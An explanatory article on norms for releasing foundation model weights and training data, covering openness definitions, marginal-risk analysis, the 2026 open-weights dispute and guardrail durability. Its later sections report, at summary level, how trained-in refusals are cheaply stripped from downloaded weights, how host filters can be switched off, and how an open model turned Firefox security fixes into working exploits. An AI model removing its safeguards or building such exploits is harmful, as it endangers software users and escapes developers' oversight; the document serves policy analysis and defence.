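# Disclosure and accountability norms for releasing foundation model weights and training data

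## What a model release contains

A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks, from answering questions to writing software. European Union law calls the corresponding category a "general-purpose AI model". Some developers offer only a website or paid access to a model on their own servers. Others post the model itself for anyone to download, and a few also publish the data and software that produced it. Disclosure and accountability norms are the laws, voluntary commitments and professional customs that address what a developer publishes, what it tells the public and regulators about safety, and who is responsible for harm after other people have copied and altered the model.

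Debate about these norms often gets stuck on the meaning of "open", which developers apply to releases that have little in common. The differences are easier to see by looking at each stage of building a model, since each produces something that developers can publish or withhold.

### How developers make a foundation model

A large language model is literally "an enormous collection of numbers," as Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* describes it. These numbers are the model's weights, also called parameters. Training sets their values, and anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it.

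Most of the training is pretraining. The developer gathers a large collection of text and sometimes images or sound, cuts it into short pieces called tokens, and has the model predict each token from those before it. An algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely, and this repeats across the whole collection. For example, the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL build the Apertus model family with the national supercomputing centre. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* that the first version was trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. For version 1.5, the team resumed pretraining with about 4 trillion more tokens for the model with 8 billion weights and 2 trillion more for the one with 70 billion.

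A pretrained model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow requests. Developers correct this by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. The Apertus team first used examples of requests with good answers, then reinforcement learning on problems whose solutions a program can check, and then pairs of answers in which one counts as better than the other. The 8-billion-weight model also had a final stage that brought its answers closer to a published charter of principles.

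Safety training uses the same techniques as other fine-tuning but with different examples, such as harmful requests followed by refusals, or pairs of answers in which the safer one is preferred. This safety-training data is tiny compared with the pretraining data, and developers often mix it with other fine-tuning data, so it can be hard to tell which examples belong to it. The resulting guardrails are in the same weights as everything else the model has learned. Companies that run a model for customers usually add other guardrails, such as a filter that blocks certain requests, but people who download the weights don't receive those.

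At the end the developer holds several separate things:

- the final weights, and usually "checkpoints", which are copies of the weights saved during training;
- the pretraining data;
- the fine-tuning data, including the safety-training data;
- code for preparing the data, for training, for testing and for running the model;
- documentation, such as a technical report, test results and a "model card" that describes intended uses and known risks.

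A developer can release or withhold each component independently of the others, as the OECD's *AI openness* stresses. The components also differ greatly in size and in who can use them. The weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), far more than an ordinary computer can handle.

There are three main types of model release. In a closed release, the developer keeps the weights and lets people use the model only through servers that it or a partner controls. In an open-weight release, anyone can download the weights, whether or not the developer also releases the training data and code. A fully open release includes the weights, training data, code and documentation.

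### The gradient of release

Those three terms leave out a good deal that matters for control. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, studied systems that developers had announced between 2018 and 2022 and arranged their release methods in six levels:

1. **Fully closed.** Nobody outside the developer can use the system, and outsiders may not know that it exists. Google's image generator Imagen was a publicly known example.
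2. **Gradual or staged.** The developer widens access in steps and uses the time between them to study harms.
3. **Hosted.** People type into a model on the developer's servers, as with the image generator Midjourney, and can do little else with it.
4. **Cloud or API access.** Other programs can connect to the model. Researchers can do more, sometimes including fine-tuning, while the developer can still watch use and limit it.
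5. **Downloadable.** The developer hands over the weights but holds back other components, such as the training data.
6. **Fully open.** Every component is available to everyone.

More open releases make outside audits and research easier but misuse harder to control. The second level, staged release, fits the scale awkwardly because it describes a timetable and can end at any of the other levels. Developers may also limit access to approved people at several levels. Solaiman considers this unreliable for downloads, since an approved researcher can pass the files on.

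Solaiman sorted the components of a release by their main use: access to the model itself, analysis of its risks, and replication of the model. Training data, fine-tuning data and test results are in the risk analysis group. Training code is in the replication group, where Solaiman sees a high risk of misuse. The groups overlap because nobody can replicate a model exactly without its original data.

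An early example of staged release is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI published in 2019 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest. Between releases, OpenAI studied the model internally and with outside partners. It could not recall a size once published, but the smaller versions were weaker, and it could still withhold the larger ones. Researchers disagreed about the decision at the time, and some continued to recommend staged release. The method works only while the remaining weights stay secret. In 2022, Stability AI first offered hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

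Moonshot has since staged a release by access channel instead of by model size. Willison (2026) reported that it opened the API for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, first and promised the full weights by 4 November 2026. This gives Moonshot some weeks to observe real use before releasing the weights, but the public can already try the full-strength model during that time.

Solaiman found that developers of language models, especially large companies with powerful models, had become more closed after GPT-2. According to the OECD, however, open-weight models made up more than half of the foundation models commercially available in 2025. OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August of that year. The two findings do not measure a single trend, because Solaiman counted prominent systems at their first release and the OECD counted models on sale.

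### Three attempts to define openness

The Open Source Initiative, an American non-profit, maintains the settled definition of "open source" software. In October 2024 it published version 1.0 of a counterpart for AI, which rests on the freedoms to use a system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. People can exercise these freedoms only if they have the system in the form a developer would choose for making changes. In the Initiative's view, that form consists of the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information".

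Data information is a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". It must cover where all the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. The developer must also list the data that is available publicly or from third parties, and say where to get it. A system can therefore qualify even if the developer keeps some of its training data private.

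Critics of the Open Source AI Definition objected that its requirements for training data were too weak. Kühn (2024), a policy fellow at the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software, argued in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"* that without stronger requirements the public cannot reproduce the process that built a system. He wrote that the Open Source Initiative weakened the standard because it did not want a definition that no existing system could meet, and that it should have issued recommendations until the field knew more. Kühn did not claim to have the right rule. He thought fully public, freely licensed data was the ideal, and expected the question of where to draw the line to take at least a decade.

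The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* argues against requiring the release of all training data, because some of it cannot lawfully be shared. Hospitals may train on patient records that they may not share, and copyright law in some places permits training on a text but not republishing it. According to the Initiative, such a requirement would limit open source AI to the small range of systems that need none of this material. The Initiative also says that training data is not equivalent to source code. Volunteers who examined existing systems for it judged that the code for training and data processing matters more for modifying a system than access to the data.

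That last finding is about modifying a model, so it does not address Kühn's complaint, which is about reproducing one. Someone adapting a model to legal work in Portuguese can do well with weights and code, but the definition mainly gives someone who doubts a developer's account of the training data a more detailed account from the same developer. The *Answers* narrow the gap by requiring developers to provide all legally shareable data, whereas the wording of the definition requires only a list of public data and its location.

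At least 20 organisations, including Mozilla and the Eclipse Foundation, endorsed the Open Source AI Definition within weeks, according to *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition* (Cassel, 2024). But OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) concluded that the definition had not gained support and that it was probably better to measure openness component by component.

The most detailed scheme of that kind is older than the definition. White, Osborne and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Openness Framework*, separate two questions that the word "open" runs together. "Completeness" is how many of a model's components the developer has released, and "openness" is whether the licences on them permit free use. The framework names 17 components and sorts releases into three classes, each of which includes everything in the class below:

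- **Class III, Open Model:** the architecture (the model's structure in code), the final weights, a technical report, test results, a model card and a "data card" with summary information about the training data.
- **Class II, Open Tooling:** in addition, the code for training, running and testing the model, and the test data.
- **Class I, Open Science:** in addition, a research paper, the training datasets, the code that prepared them and checkpoints from the course of training.

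Class I requires the datasets, under any licence or none, and White and colleagues expressly include fine-tuning and alignment data as well as pretraining data. A developer may link to raw data held elsewhere if it supplies the processing code. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) endorses this top class but would accept a thoroughly documented, auditable account in place of the data. Developers assign their own classifications, and the framework relies on other people to dispute false claims.

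Judging a release's completeness separately from its licence changes which models count as open. Solaiman counted BLOOM, a multilingual model that more than 1,000 researchers built, as fully open. White and colleagues call it "source-available" because its licence restricts some uses. The Open Source Initiative thought it would probably qualify as open source under a different licence.

The G7's digital and technology ministers approved a *Vision on AI Openness Opportunities and Shared Language* in Paris on 29 May 2026 (G7, 2026). This non-binding text defines four labels for model releases. "Weights Available AI" includes the weights and the code to run them, under a licence that restricts use. "Open Weights AI" includes the same contents under an open source licence. "Open Source AI" adds the training code and the training data, except for data whose sharing is "legally or technically impossible",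 which the developer must describe instead. "Open Source AI with Open Data" includes all the training data.

The Open Source Initiative, which helped draft the text, acknowledges that the third label is stricter than the initiative's own definition, because the label lets a description replace data only where the data cannot be published. Kühn's objection thus gained some acceptance, and the fourth label names the standard he thought ideal.

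The schemes differ in two ways that bear on safety. White and colleagues require test results and a model card even in their lowest class, while the G7 ministers' labels depend only on weights, code, data and licence, so a model could earn the highest label without any documentation of its risks. The second difference concerns data that a developer could lawfully publish but considers too dangerous to release, which is how some researchers regard safety-training data. On a plain reading, the G7 exception for legal or technical impossibility does not cover such data. The Open Source Initiative's exception for data that a developer cannot share "for explainable reasons" might. White and colleagues advise developers to document limits on sharing that arise from "privacy or sensitivity", but still list the datasets as mandatory for Class I.

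A single score can hide which training data a developer has withheld. The index in Artificial Analysis' *AA Openness Index Spec* averages the marks for pretraining data and data from later training, so a developer that withholds only its fine-tuning data can receive the same score as one that withholds only its pretraining data.

### Five releases compared

| Release | Weights | Pretraining data | Fine-tuning and safety-training data | Code | Documentation |
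|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | System card |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Public | Not public | Not public | Some infrastructure code | Technical report, model card |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Public | Not public | Not public | Code to run the model | Model card |
| OLMo 3 (Allen Institute for AI) | Public | Public | Public | Public | Technical report |
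| Apertus 1.5 (Swiss institutions) | Public, after acceptance of a use policy | Public | Public | Public | Technical report, model cards, charter |

Kimi K3 does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, although Moonshot called it the world's first open-source model of its size, as Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. It fails because the definition requires information about the training data, and NVIDIA's catalogue lists the data's size, collection and labelling as undisclosed. Moonshot did publish more than the weights. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* lists a technical report and several software tools. In the G7 vocabulary, K3 is "Open Weights" or "Weights Available", depending on whether its modified licence counts as restrictive. James Landay, who directs the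 Stanford institute, calls releases of this type "open distribution".

OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5 are the fully open models in the group. The Allen Institute, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, has released its OLMo models this way since the first one, which passed the Open Source Initiative's trial assessment. For Apertus, Xu and colleagues publish a list through which anyone can find and download every training dataset, including the fine-tuning mixture and the preference pairs, but their download page records each user's agreement to an acceptable-use policy. Under Solaiman's strict wording, a fully open system cannot be gated, so Apertus would not reach the top level. This objection seems minor, since recording agreement does not hinder a reader who wants to check the data.

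Claude Fable 5 has an entry in only one column, but its system card discloses information about the model's tests and safeguards that published code would not provide. A ranking by components measures only how much a developer releases, which is separate from how much it reports about safety.

### Copies and descriptions

Nobody can recall published weights. White and colleagues count this among the distinctive properties of open models, along with the developer's inability to monitor or moderate use. Each download is a complete copy that works without the developer. If Moonshot removed K3 from Hugging Face, the website where it posted the files, new downloads from that page would stop, but existing copies would still work. A company that hosts its own model can close an abusive account, quickly add a filter or withdraw the model. A developer that finds a flaw in an open-weight model can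 only publish a better version and hope that people switch. The same holds for a dataset once others have copied it, so publishing safety-training data is as irreversible as publishing weights.

A data card or training-data summary records only what the developer noticed and chose to write down, and readers have to take its accuracy largely on trust. An outsider needs the data itself to search for a particular book, count how often a false claim occurs, look for questions from a test on which the model scored well, or train small models with and without some of the material and compare them. Lists of web sources fall between a summary and the data itself, but the Open Source Initiative warns that public data can disappear as links break or owners take pages down. A list that was accurate on the day of release may therefore later point to material that no auditor can obtain.

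## Marginal risk and the dispute over open weights

Because releasing weights is irreversible, a developer has to judge their dangers beforehand. That judgement depends on a comparison. An open-weight model may help a criminal write a convincing phishing email, but so may the models the criminal already uses. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and other tools. As a formula:

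marginal risk = P(harm with the release) − P(harm without the release)

Suppose the chance of a certain kind of attack next year is 4% if a developer withholds a model and 5% if the developer publishes it. The marginal risk of publishing is one percentage point, although the total risk is 5%. The marginal risk would be negative if the release helped defenders more than attackers.

Analysts can observe the world with the release or the world without it, but not both, so they have to estimate the other. They also have to decide what the world without the release contains. It might contain only search engines and textbooks, or also closed models, older open-weight models and whatever rivals would publish anyway. Each addition makes the marginal risk look smaller, so two people who agree on what a model can do may still disagree about whether releasing it is dangerous.

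### From a framework to a policy

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, designed a procedure for assessing the marginal risk of misuse. It has six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on AI openness, lists as follows:

1. Specify the threat: who would attack whom, and how.
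2. Analyse the risk that exists without open models.
3. Analyse the defences that exist without open models.
4. Present evidence of the risk that publishing the weights would add.
5. Analyse how hard it would be to defend against that added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues used the framework to examine earlier research on misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. They found the research insufficient to establish how much risk open models add to existing technology. Earlier researchers disagreed partly because they covered different steps of the framework and made different assumptions. For example, one researcher might show that a model will describe a dangerous procedure, while a critic replies that the risk already existed because a search engine finds the same description. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low in some cases,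 but the lack of good research on other cases doesn't show that the risk is low there too.

The US government adopted the same kind of comparison a few months later. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had called for a study of powerful models with public weights, and the task fell to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. It received 332 public comments. In NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a risk counts as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

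- It is greater for models with public weights than for comparable closed models.
- It is greater for powerful foundation models than for smaller models and other technology, such as search engines.
- It comes from future releases, over and above the open-weight models already available.

NTIA found that no model of the time, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than they could get from the internet. It called the marginal risk in cybersecurity unclear and thought the largest near-term increase might come from help with phishing and similar deception. It concluded that the evidence was not enough either to justify restricting open weights or to show that restrictions would never be appropriate.

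NTIA recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act. Officials would collect evidence through research and, where appropriate, compulsory audits and disclosures. They would compare this evidence with thresholds set in advance, and might restrict access to some models if the risk grew. NTIA also wanted officials to track how long open models take to match new capabilities of closed ones.

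NTIA acknowledged a timing problem with this plan. Most researchers study models that developers have already released, so evidence that would justify withholding a model may arrive after its release. Testing the best closed models gives earlier warning, because open models tend to catch up within months or years, but the warning is useful only if officials can act on it before open models catch up.

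### The case for open weights

Supporters of open weights rely on claims about research, competition, privacy, scrutiny and risk. Each of these claims has drawn an objection.

**Research access.** Some safety research, such as studying how a model represents information internally, is possible only with the weights. NTIA noted that public weights let universities, non-profits and individuals without models of their own take part. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lists some of the institute's own work among the beneficiaries of open weights. One objection is that developers could give the weights only to vetted researchers. That would serve many research projects, but it would let developers choose their own critics, and an approved researcher could still pass the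 files on, as Solaiman warned.

**Competition.** Firms can build on an open-weight model without training their own or paying its developer for every use. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter signed by technology companies and hosted by Microsoft, argues that this creates competition among makers of models, chips, cloud services and applications. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI put the average cost at $12.50 for Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. Critics reply that some open-weight prices reflect subsidies and may not last. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), leading Chinese developers are sustaining heavy losses with state support, and new licences already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

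A hospital can run a downloaded model on its own computers without sending patient records to the developer. Few critics dispute this benefit, but they worry that the same privacy keeps the developer from seeing a criminal's requests. Developers of closed models can promise confidentiality by contract, though customers have to trust that promise.

More people can look for faults in a model that anyone can download. The letter's signatories compare this with open source software, where public inspection has often improved security, and point out that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. But programmers can read source code, whereas nobody can read a model's behaviour directly from its billions of weights, and most open-weight developers withhold the training data that might help explain it. An attacker may also gain a good deal by keeping an old model with weak guardrails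 after a corrected version is released, whereas running an old, faulty copy of a web server gains them nothing.

Supporters say that releasing weights adds little risk because people can get most of the same help elsewhere. Their other four claims describe benefits, which might not outweigh a large increase in the chance of a disaster, so their case depends heavily on this one. NTIA's 2024 findings on weapons supported it, but those findings concerned that year's models, and more capable models need their own assessment.

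### The case against

In 2023 Elizabeth Seger and colleagues made the opposing case in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They accepted that openness had usually benefited software and AI, but worried that some highly capable models they expected in the near future might pose risks extreme enough to outweigh the benefits of publication. They recommended that developers not open-source such models, at least initially, and look for other ways to provide the benefits of openness. Their argument is therefore compatible with publishing most models.

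Critics worry first that released weights cannot be recalled. NTIA gave the example of the French company Mistral, which released its model Mixtral 8x7b through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it. Supporters reply that permanence is also useful. AISI lists among the benefits of open weights that they give users a dependable base that the provider cannot change or withdraw. Permanence does harm only if the model turns out to be dangerous, which could be a reason to test it thoroughly before release, although testers sometimes miss problems.

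A developer also cannot see or block misuse of an open-weight model on other people's computers. Data centres might provide some control, since NTIA observed that users of large models are more likely to rely on commercial data centres, whose owners could enforce their own rules. This control weakens as small models improve. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by a research organisation that tracks AI progress, includes an August 2025 estimate that models able to run on consumer graphics cards match the best AI systems within a year.

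People who hold the weights can also remove trained-in guardrails. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, this can be done to one recent Chinese model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Supporters of open weights answer that people trick closed models into giving forbidden answers too. NTIA agreed, but noted that developers of closed models can limit such attempts in ways that don't work reliably once the weights are public.

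All of these problems become more serious as models become more capable, since a permanent, unmonitored copy of a weak model does little harm. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing in two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Supporters of open weights can reply that better models also help defenders, and that an open model that only catches up with closed ones adds no new capability. The second reply is an argument about marginal risk, and its strength depends on the baseline used for comparison.

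### The shifting baseline

A regulator might permit any release with a marginal risk below two percentage points. Suppose the chance of some disaster is 5%, and ten developers then publish models one after another, each raising it by one point. If the regulator compares each model with the risk just before its release, all ten pass, and the chance of disaster rises to 15%.

If p₀ is the original risk and pₙ the risk after the nth release, the ten marginal risks add up as follows:

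(p₁ − p₀) + (p₂ − p₁) + … + (p₁₀ − p₉) = p₁₀ − p₀ = 10 points

The intermediate values cancel. The regulator tests each bracket separately and never tests the total on the right. NTIA moves the baseline in this way by requiring that a risk exceed that of models already released. It recognized part of the danger, warning that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

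A developer could reply that comparing with the present is correct. When the tenth developer decides, the other nine models are already public, so withholding the tenth keeps the risk at 14% rather than returning it to 5%. This is right for one developer, but a regulator sets a rule for all ten, so its choice affects the full ten points. The regulator could instead cap the total increase. With a cap of five points, the first five models would pass and the sixth would fail. But a cap would give developers a reason to publish early, before others used up the allowance, and the sixth model might be one of the safer ones.

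The example also assumes that the risks can simply be summed. If ten models can do the same things, an attacker needs only one of them, and the later nine add very little risk. An increase of one point per model is plausible if each new model can do something its predecessors could not, or is cheap enough for new attackers to use. Defences may also improve between releases. If software makers fix enough weaknesses, total risk could stay level even though each release leaves it a point higher than it would otherwise have been. This is why Kapoor and colleagues ask analysts to examine defences separately.

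Rival developers create a harder problem. If each developer correctly believes that another will publish an equivalent model anyway, the marginal risk of each release is close to zero, so everyone publishes. A common rule could prevent this, but only among developers who have to follow it. Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models, so an American rule would not be enough.

Closed developers use marginal-risk arguments too. In June 2026 Anthropic objected to an export-control order against its own technology, arguing that other models, including GPT-5.5, offered the same capability. The Next Web noted that supporters of open weights made much the same case a month later. But GPT-5.5 is also closed, so OpenAI can still monitor its users. A comparison between a closed model and an open one must also account for the loss of monitoring.

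### The open letter and Anthropic's refusal

The letter in support of open weights is dated 24 July 2026, when some American officials were reportedly considering banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, led the effort. Forkast counted more than 25 companies as signatories at launch, including Microsoft, Meta and Palantir, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Google and OpenAI signed the following weekend. That left Anthropic as the only leading AI laboratory to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Amazon's cloud division signed next, although its chief executive, Matt Garman, said that parts of the letter needed "further definition over time", according to Capital Brief. Microsoft's later copy of the letter lists about 270 organisations, including Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and several security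 companies.

The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models comparable to the advanced AI attackers already use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They ask policymakers to widen access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid premature restrictions. They say protections should respond to "real and demonstrated harms".

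NTIA's timing problem applies to that last request, because the weights are already public by the time somebody demonstrates a harm. The letter also contains no estimate of marginal risk for any model. Many signatories have a commercial interest in the outcome. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observed that Nvidia benefits from every additional model that needs its chips. Anthropic has the opposite interest because it sells access to closed models, but Google and OpenAI also sell such access and still signed the letter.

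Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a statement on the company's website that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear is that authoritarian governments will build more powerful AI than the United States. He considers the publication of weights irrelevant to that threat, since the most dangerous model might be one a government trains in secret. He also fears that models will be misused for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or will pursue goals their developers did not intend. He thinks open weights may be riskier than closed ones in these cases, but argues that banning American businesses from using them would not help, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

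Amodei supports three measures instead:

- stricter controls on the sale of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China;
- action against industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a more advanced one;
- compulsory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

He recognised that testing would have to be global to be effective, so China would need to take part. He thought this might be possible for biological weapons, since China also has an interest in preventing them.

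The two sides agree on more than their public quarrel suggested. Both oppose a general ban and accept targeted measures against improper distillation, and Amodei agrees that open weights widen access and give customers more control. They disagree about whether wide access favours defenders. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to favour attackers, and gives biology as his example. A sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while producing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. In software, by contrast, a company can sometimes fix a fault within days. Whether openness helps or hurts defenders therefore depends on the threat.

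Amodei wants developers to estimate an open model's marginal risk by testing it before release, while they can still withhold the weights. The signatories would leave open models unrestricted until someone shows harm.

### The House committees' report

On 20 November 2026 the US House Select Committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee published a report on their seven-month investigation into Chinese open-weight models. The Select Committee announced it in *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). Investigators obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They also received classified briefings and consulted AI developers, security executives and academic researchers.

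The committees made five findings:

- American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and much of that use is hard to track.
- Firms choose these models for their cost, adaptability and performance, and the United States lacks a competitive alternative.
- Much of the apparent progress of Chinese developers comes from capabilities extracted from American models.
- China distributes open weights deliberately, to make other countries depend on its technology.
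- The risks are growing as the models improve, and ordinary tests may miss differences in their behaviour and security.

The committees compare the situation with that of Huawei and ZTE, Chinese firms whose cheap network equipment Congress later paid billions of dollars to remove. They think a model would be harder to trace than equipment, because people can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. Anysphere, for example, built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

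Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that one of the 12 recommendations would prohibit Chinese models in federal systems and contract work, and another would remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. But the committees do not oppose open weights as such. They also propose a "national American open-weight initiative" that would combine public computing power, shared testing facilities and lawful access to leading American models for training, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Rogin and Frankel's *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* reports that Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the China committee, had also argued for leading in open models.

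Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, praised the proposed initiative but found the committees vague about specific security risks. He wrote that any AI system could have hidden faults and that the companies in the investigation seemed to be taking precautions. DoorDash, for instance, said it treats a model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted. Uren thought the greater danger was that American laboratories would lose to Chinese models that are good enough and much cheaper.

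This dependence is separate from the risk that a release helps attackers. Keeping Chinese models out of federal offices may protect those offices from hidden faults or a sudden change of licence, but criminals could still download the weights. As evidence of misuse, the committees cite public reports that an attacker breached several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026, using a Chinese open-source tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The case shows that criminals use open models in serious attacks, but it doesn't establish whether the attacker would have failed with other tools, which must be known to estimate marginal risk.

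The committees also challenge the assumption that Chinese models remain safely six months behind American ones, which they say is no longer true, especially in cybersecurity.

### How far open models lag

Several organisations have measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. They compare an open-weight model's results with those of older closed models and count the months between the release dates.

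| Source | Models | Subject | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Leading open models | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Leading open models since January 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

AISI tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, in two ways. On 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software faults, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence because it has fewer of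 them. They also lack the active defenders of a real network. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so by its tests the gap had narrowed.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) independently reached a similar result. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's cyber capabilities resemble those of Opus 4.6, while its overall capabilities resemble those of GPT-5.2, which came out six months before GLM-5.2.

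The committees' claim that the six-month lag has disappeared rests on a narrower comparison. They cite an unnamed American developer that found Z.ai's newest model comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete cyber exploits, which are working attacks on software faults. This appears to be Anthropic's assessment of GLM-5.3, reported in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026). Mythos Preview dates from April and GLM-5.3 from August, so the lag on that task was about four months. A month before the committees' report, Epoch published an estimate of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 on its broader cyber index. Both results may be correct, since a model can catch up faster at one skill than at others, but they do not support the general claim that the six-month lag has disappeared.

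A lag in months is also an incomplete measure of danger. Defenders can use it to estimate how long they have before a capability becomes available without the same safeguards, but the capability gap can change while the lag stays the same. In May, Epoch AI estimated the average gap at 8 points on its capability index, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If closed models suddenly improved and the lag remained four months, defenders would have the same time to prepare for a much larger change.

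### Epoch's study of GLM 5.3

After a software company publishes a security fix, some time passes before users receive it. In October 2026, Ament, Edelman, Barry and colleagues at Epoch AI reported in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM 5.3 could use this interval to attack the Firefox web browser. The model produced working exploits for six recent releases, for about $1,000 each. A user only had to visit a web page for an attacker to read files on their computer.

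According to the Russian-language article *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), the researchers failed to reproduce the Firefox attack on Google's Chrome despite spending around $100,000. After they notified Mozilla, which makes Firefox, it fixed a previously unpublished vulnerability that all six attacks had used. This partly supports the claim that outside scrutiny helps defenders, although a team with access to a capable closed model might have found the same vulnerability.

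Closed models already had a related ability. In June, Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported that Mythos had built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox security fixes. The studies used different tests, so their success rates are not comparable. Still, someone who counts closed models in the baseline could argue that GLM 5.3 added little, because AI could already turn fixes into attacks.

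This reasoning is incomplete because most criminals could not use the earlier model, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release. Their alternatives were weaker models, closed models with guardrails and monitoring, or their own skill. Compared with those, a downloadable model that can do the work for $1,000 adds substantially to what attackers can do, at least if they lack the expertise to do the work themselves.

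The study therefore weakens the claim that open weights add little risk in cybersecurity, though it does not quantify the increase. Epoch's researchers specified a threat and showed that an open model could carry it out cheaply. They also identified a defence, which is for software companies to shorten the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it. A full assessment under Kapoor's framework would also need to estimate how often attackers would have succeeded without GLM 5.3 and how quickly browser makers can shorten that delay. Such an assessment would apply only to cyberattacks. AISI cautions against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber tests, and the same caution applies here, particularly to biology, where a defence may take years to deliver.

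## How well guardrails survive the release of weights

A release adds less risk if the model still refuses to help with a weapon or a cyberattack after an attacker has downloaded it. Whether it still refuses depends on the kind of protection. Developers can train refusals into the weights or keep hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it, and a host can run filters and monitoring around the model.

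### What a person who downloads the weights still faces

A model that has learned to refuse a request usually keeps the knowledge it would need to answer. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes earlier research that describes fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" over abilities the model still has. Someone who runs the downloaded weights unchanged will therefore get the refusals, but these last only as long as the fine-tuning that produced them stays intact.

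People can remove trained-in refusals quickly and cheaply. The Financial Times showed this in May 2026 with models from Meta and Google, and The Irish Times also published the investigation as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). Google replied that this was a known challenge "facing all open models".

Filters and monitoring run on the host's servers, so they don't come with downloaded weights. Some developers, including Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA, publish filters for others to install. An honest business may well use one, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who controls the computer can switch it off. People who use an open-weight model through a hosting company are still subject to whatever filters that company runs.

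Gaps in a model's knowledge remain after its weights are released. If the model learned almost nothing about a subject, an attacker has no hidden answer to uncover. The attacker would have to train the model on the subject or supply the information with each request, and both require having the information.

Z.ai, the maker of the GLM models, states much of this in a risk framework it produced with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. The framework, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), concludes that developers should set stricter limits on dangerous capabilities for open-weight models than for closed ones, because they lose control of open-weight models after release.

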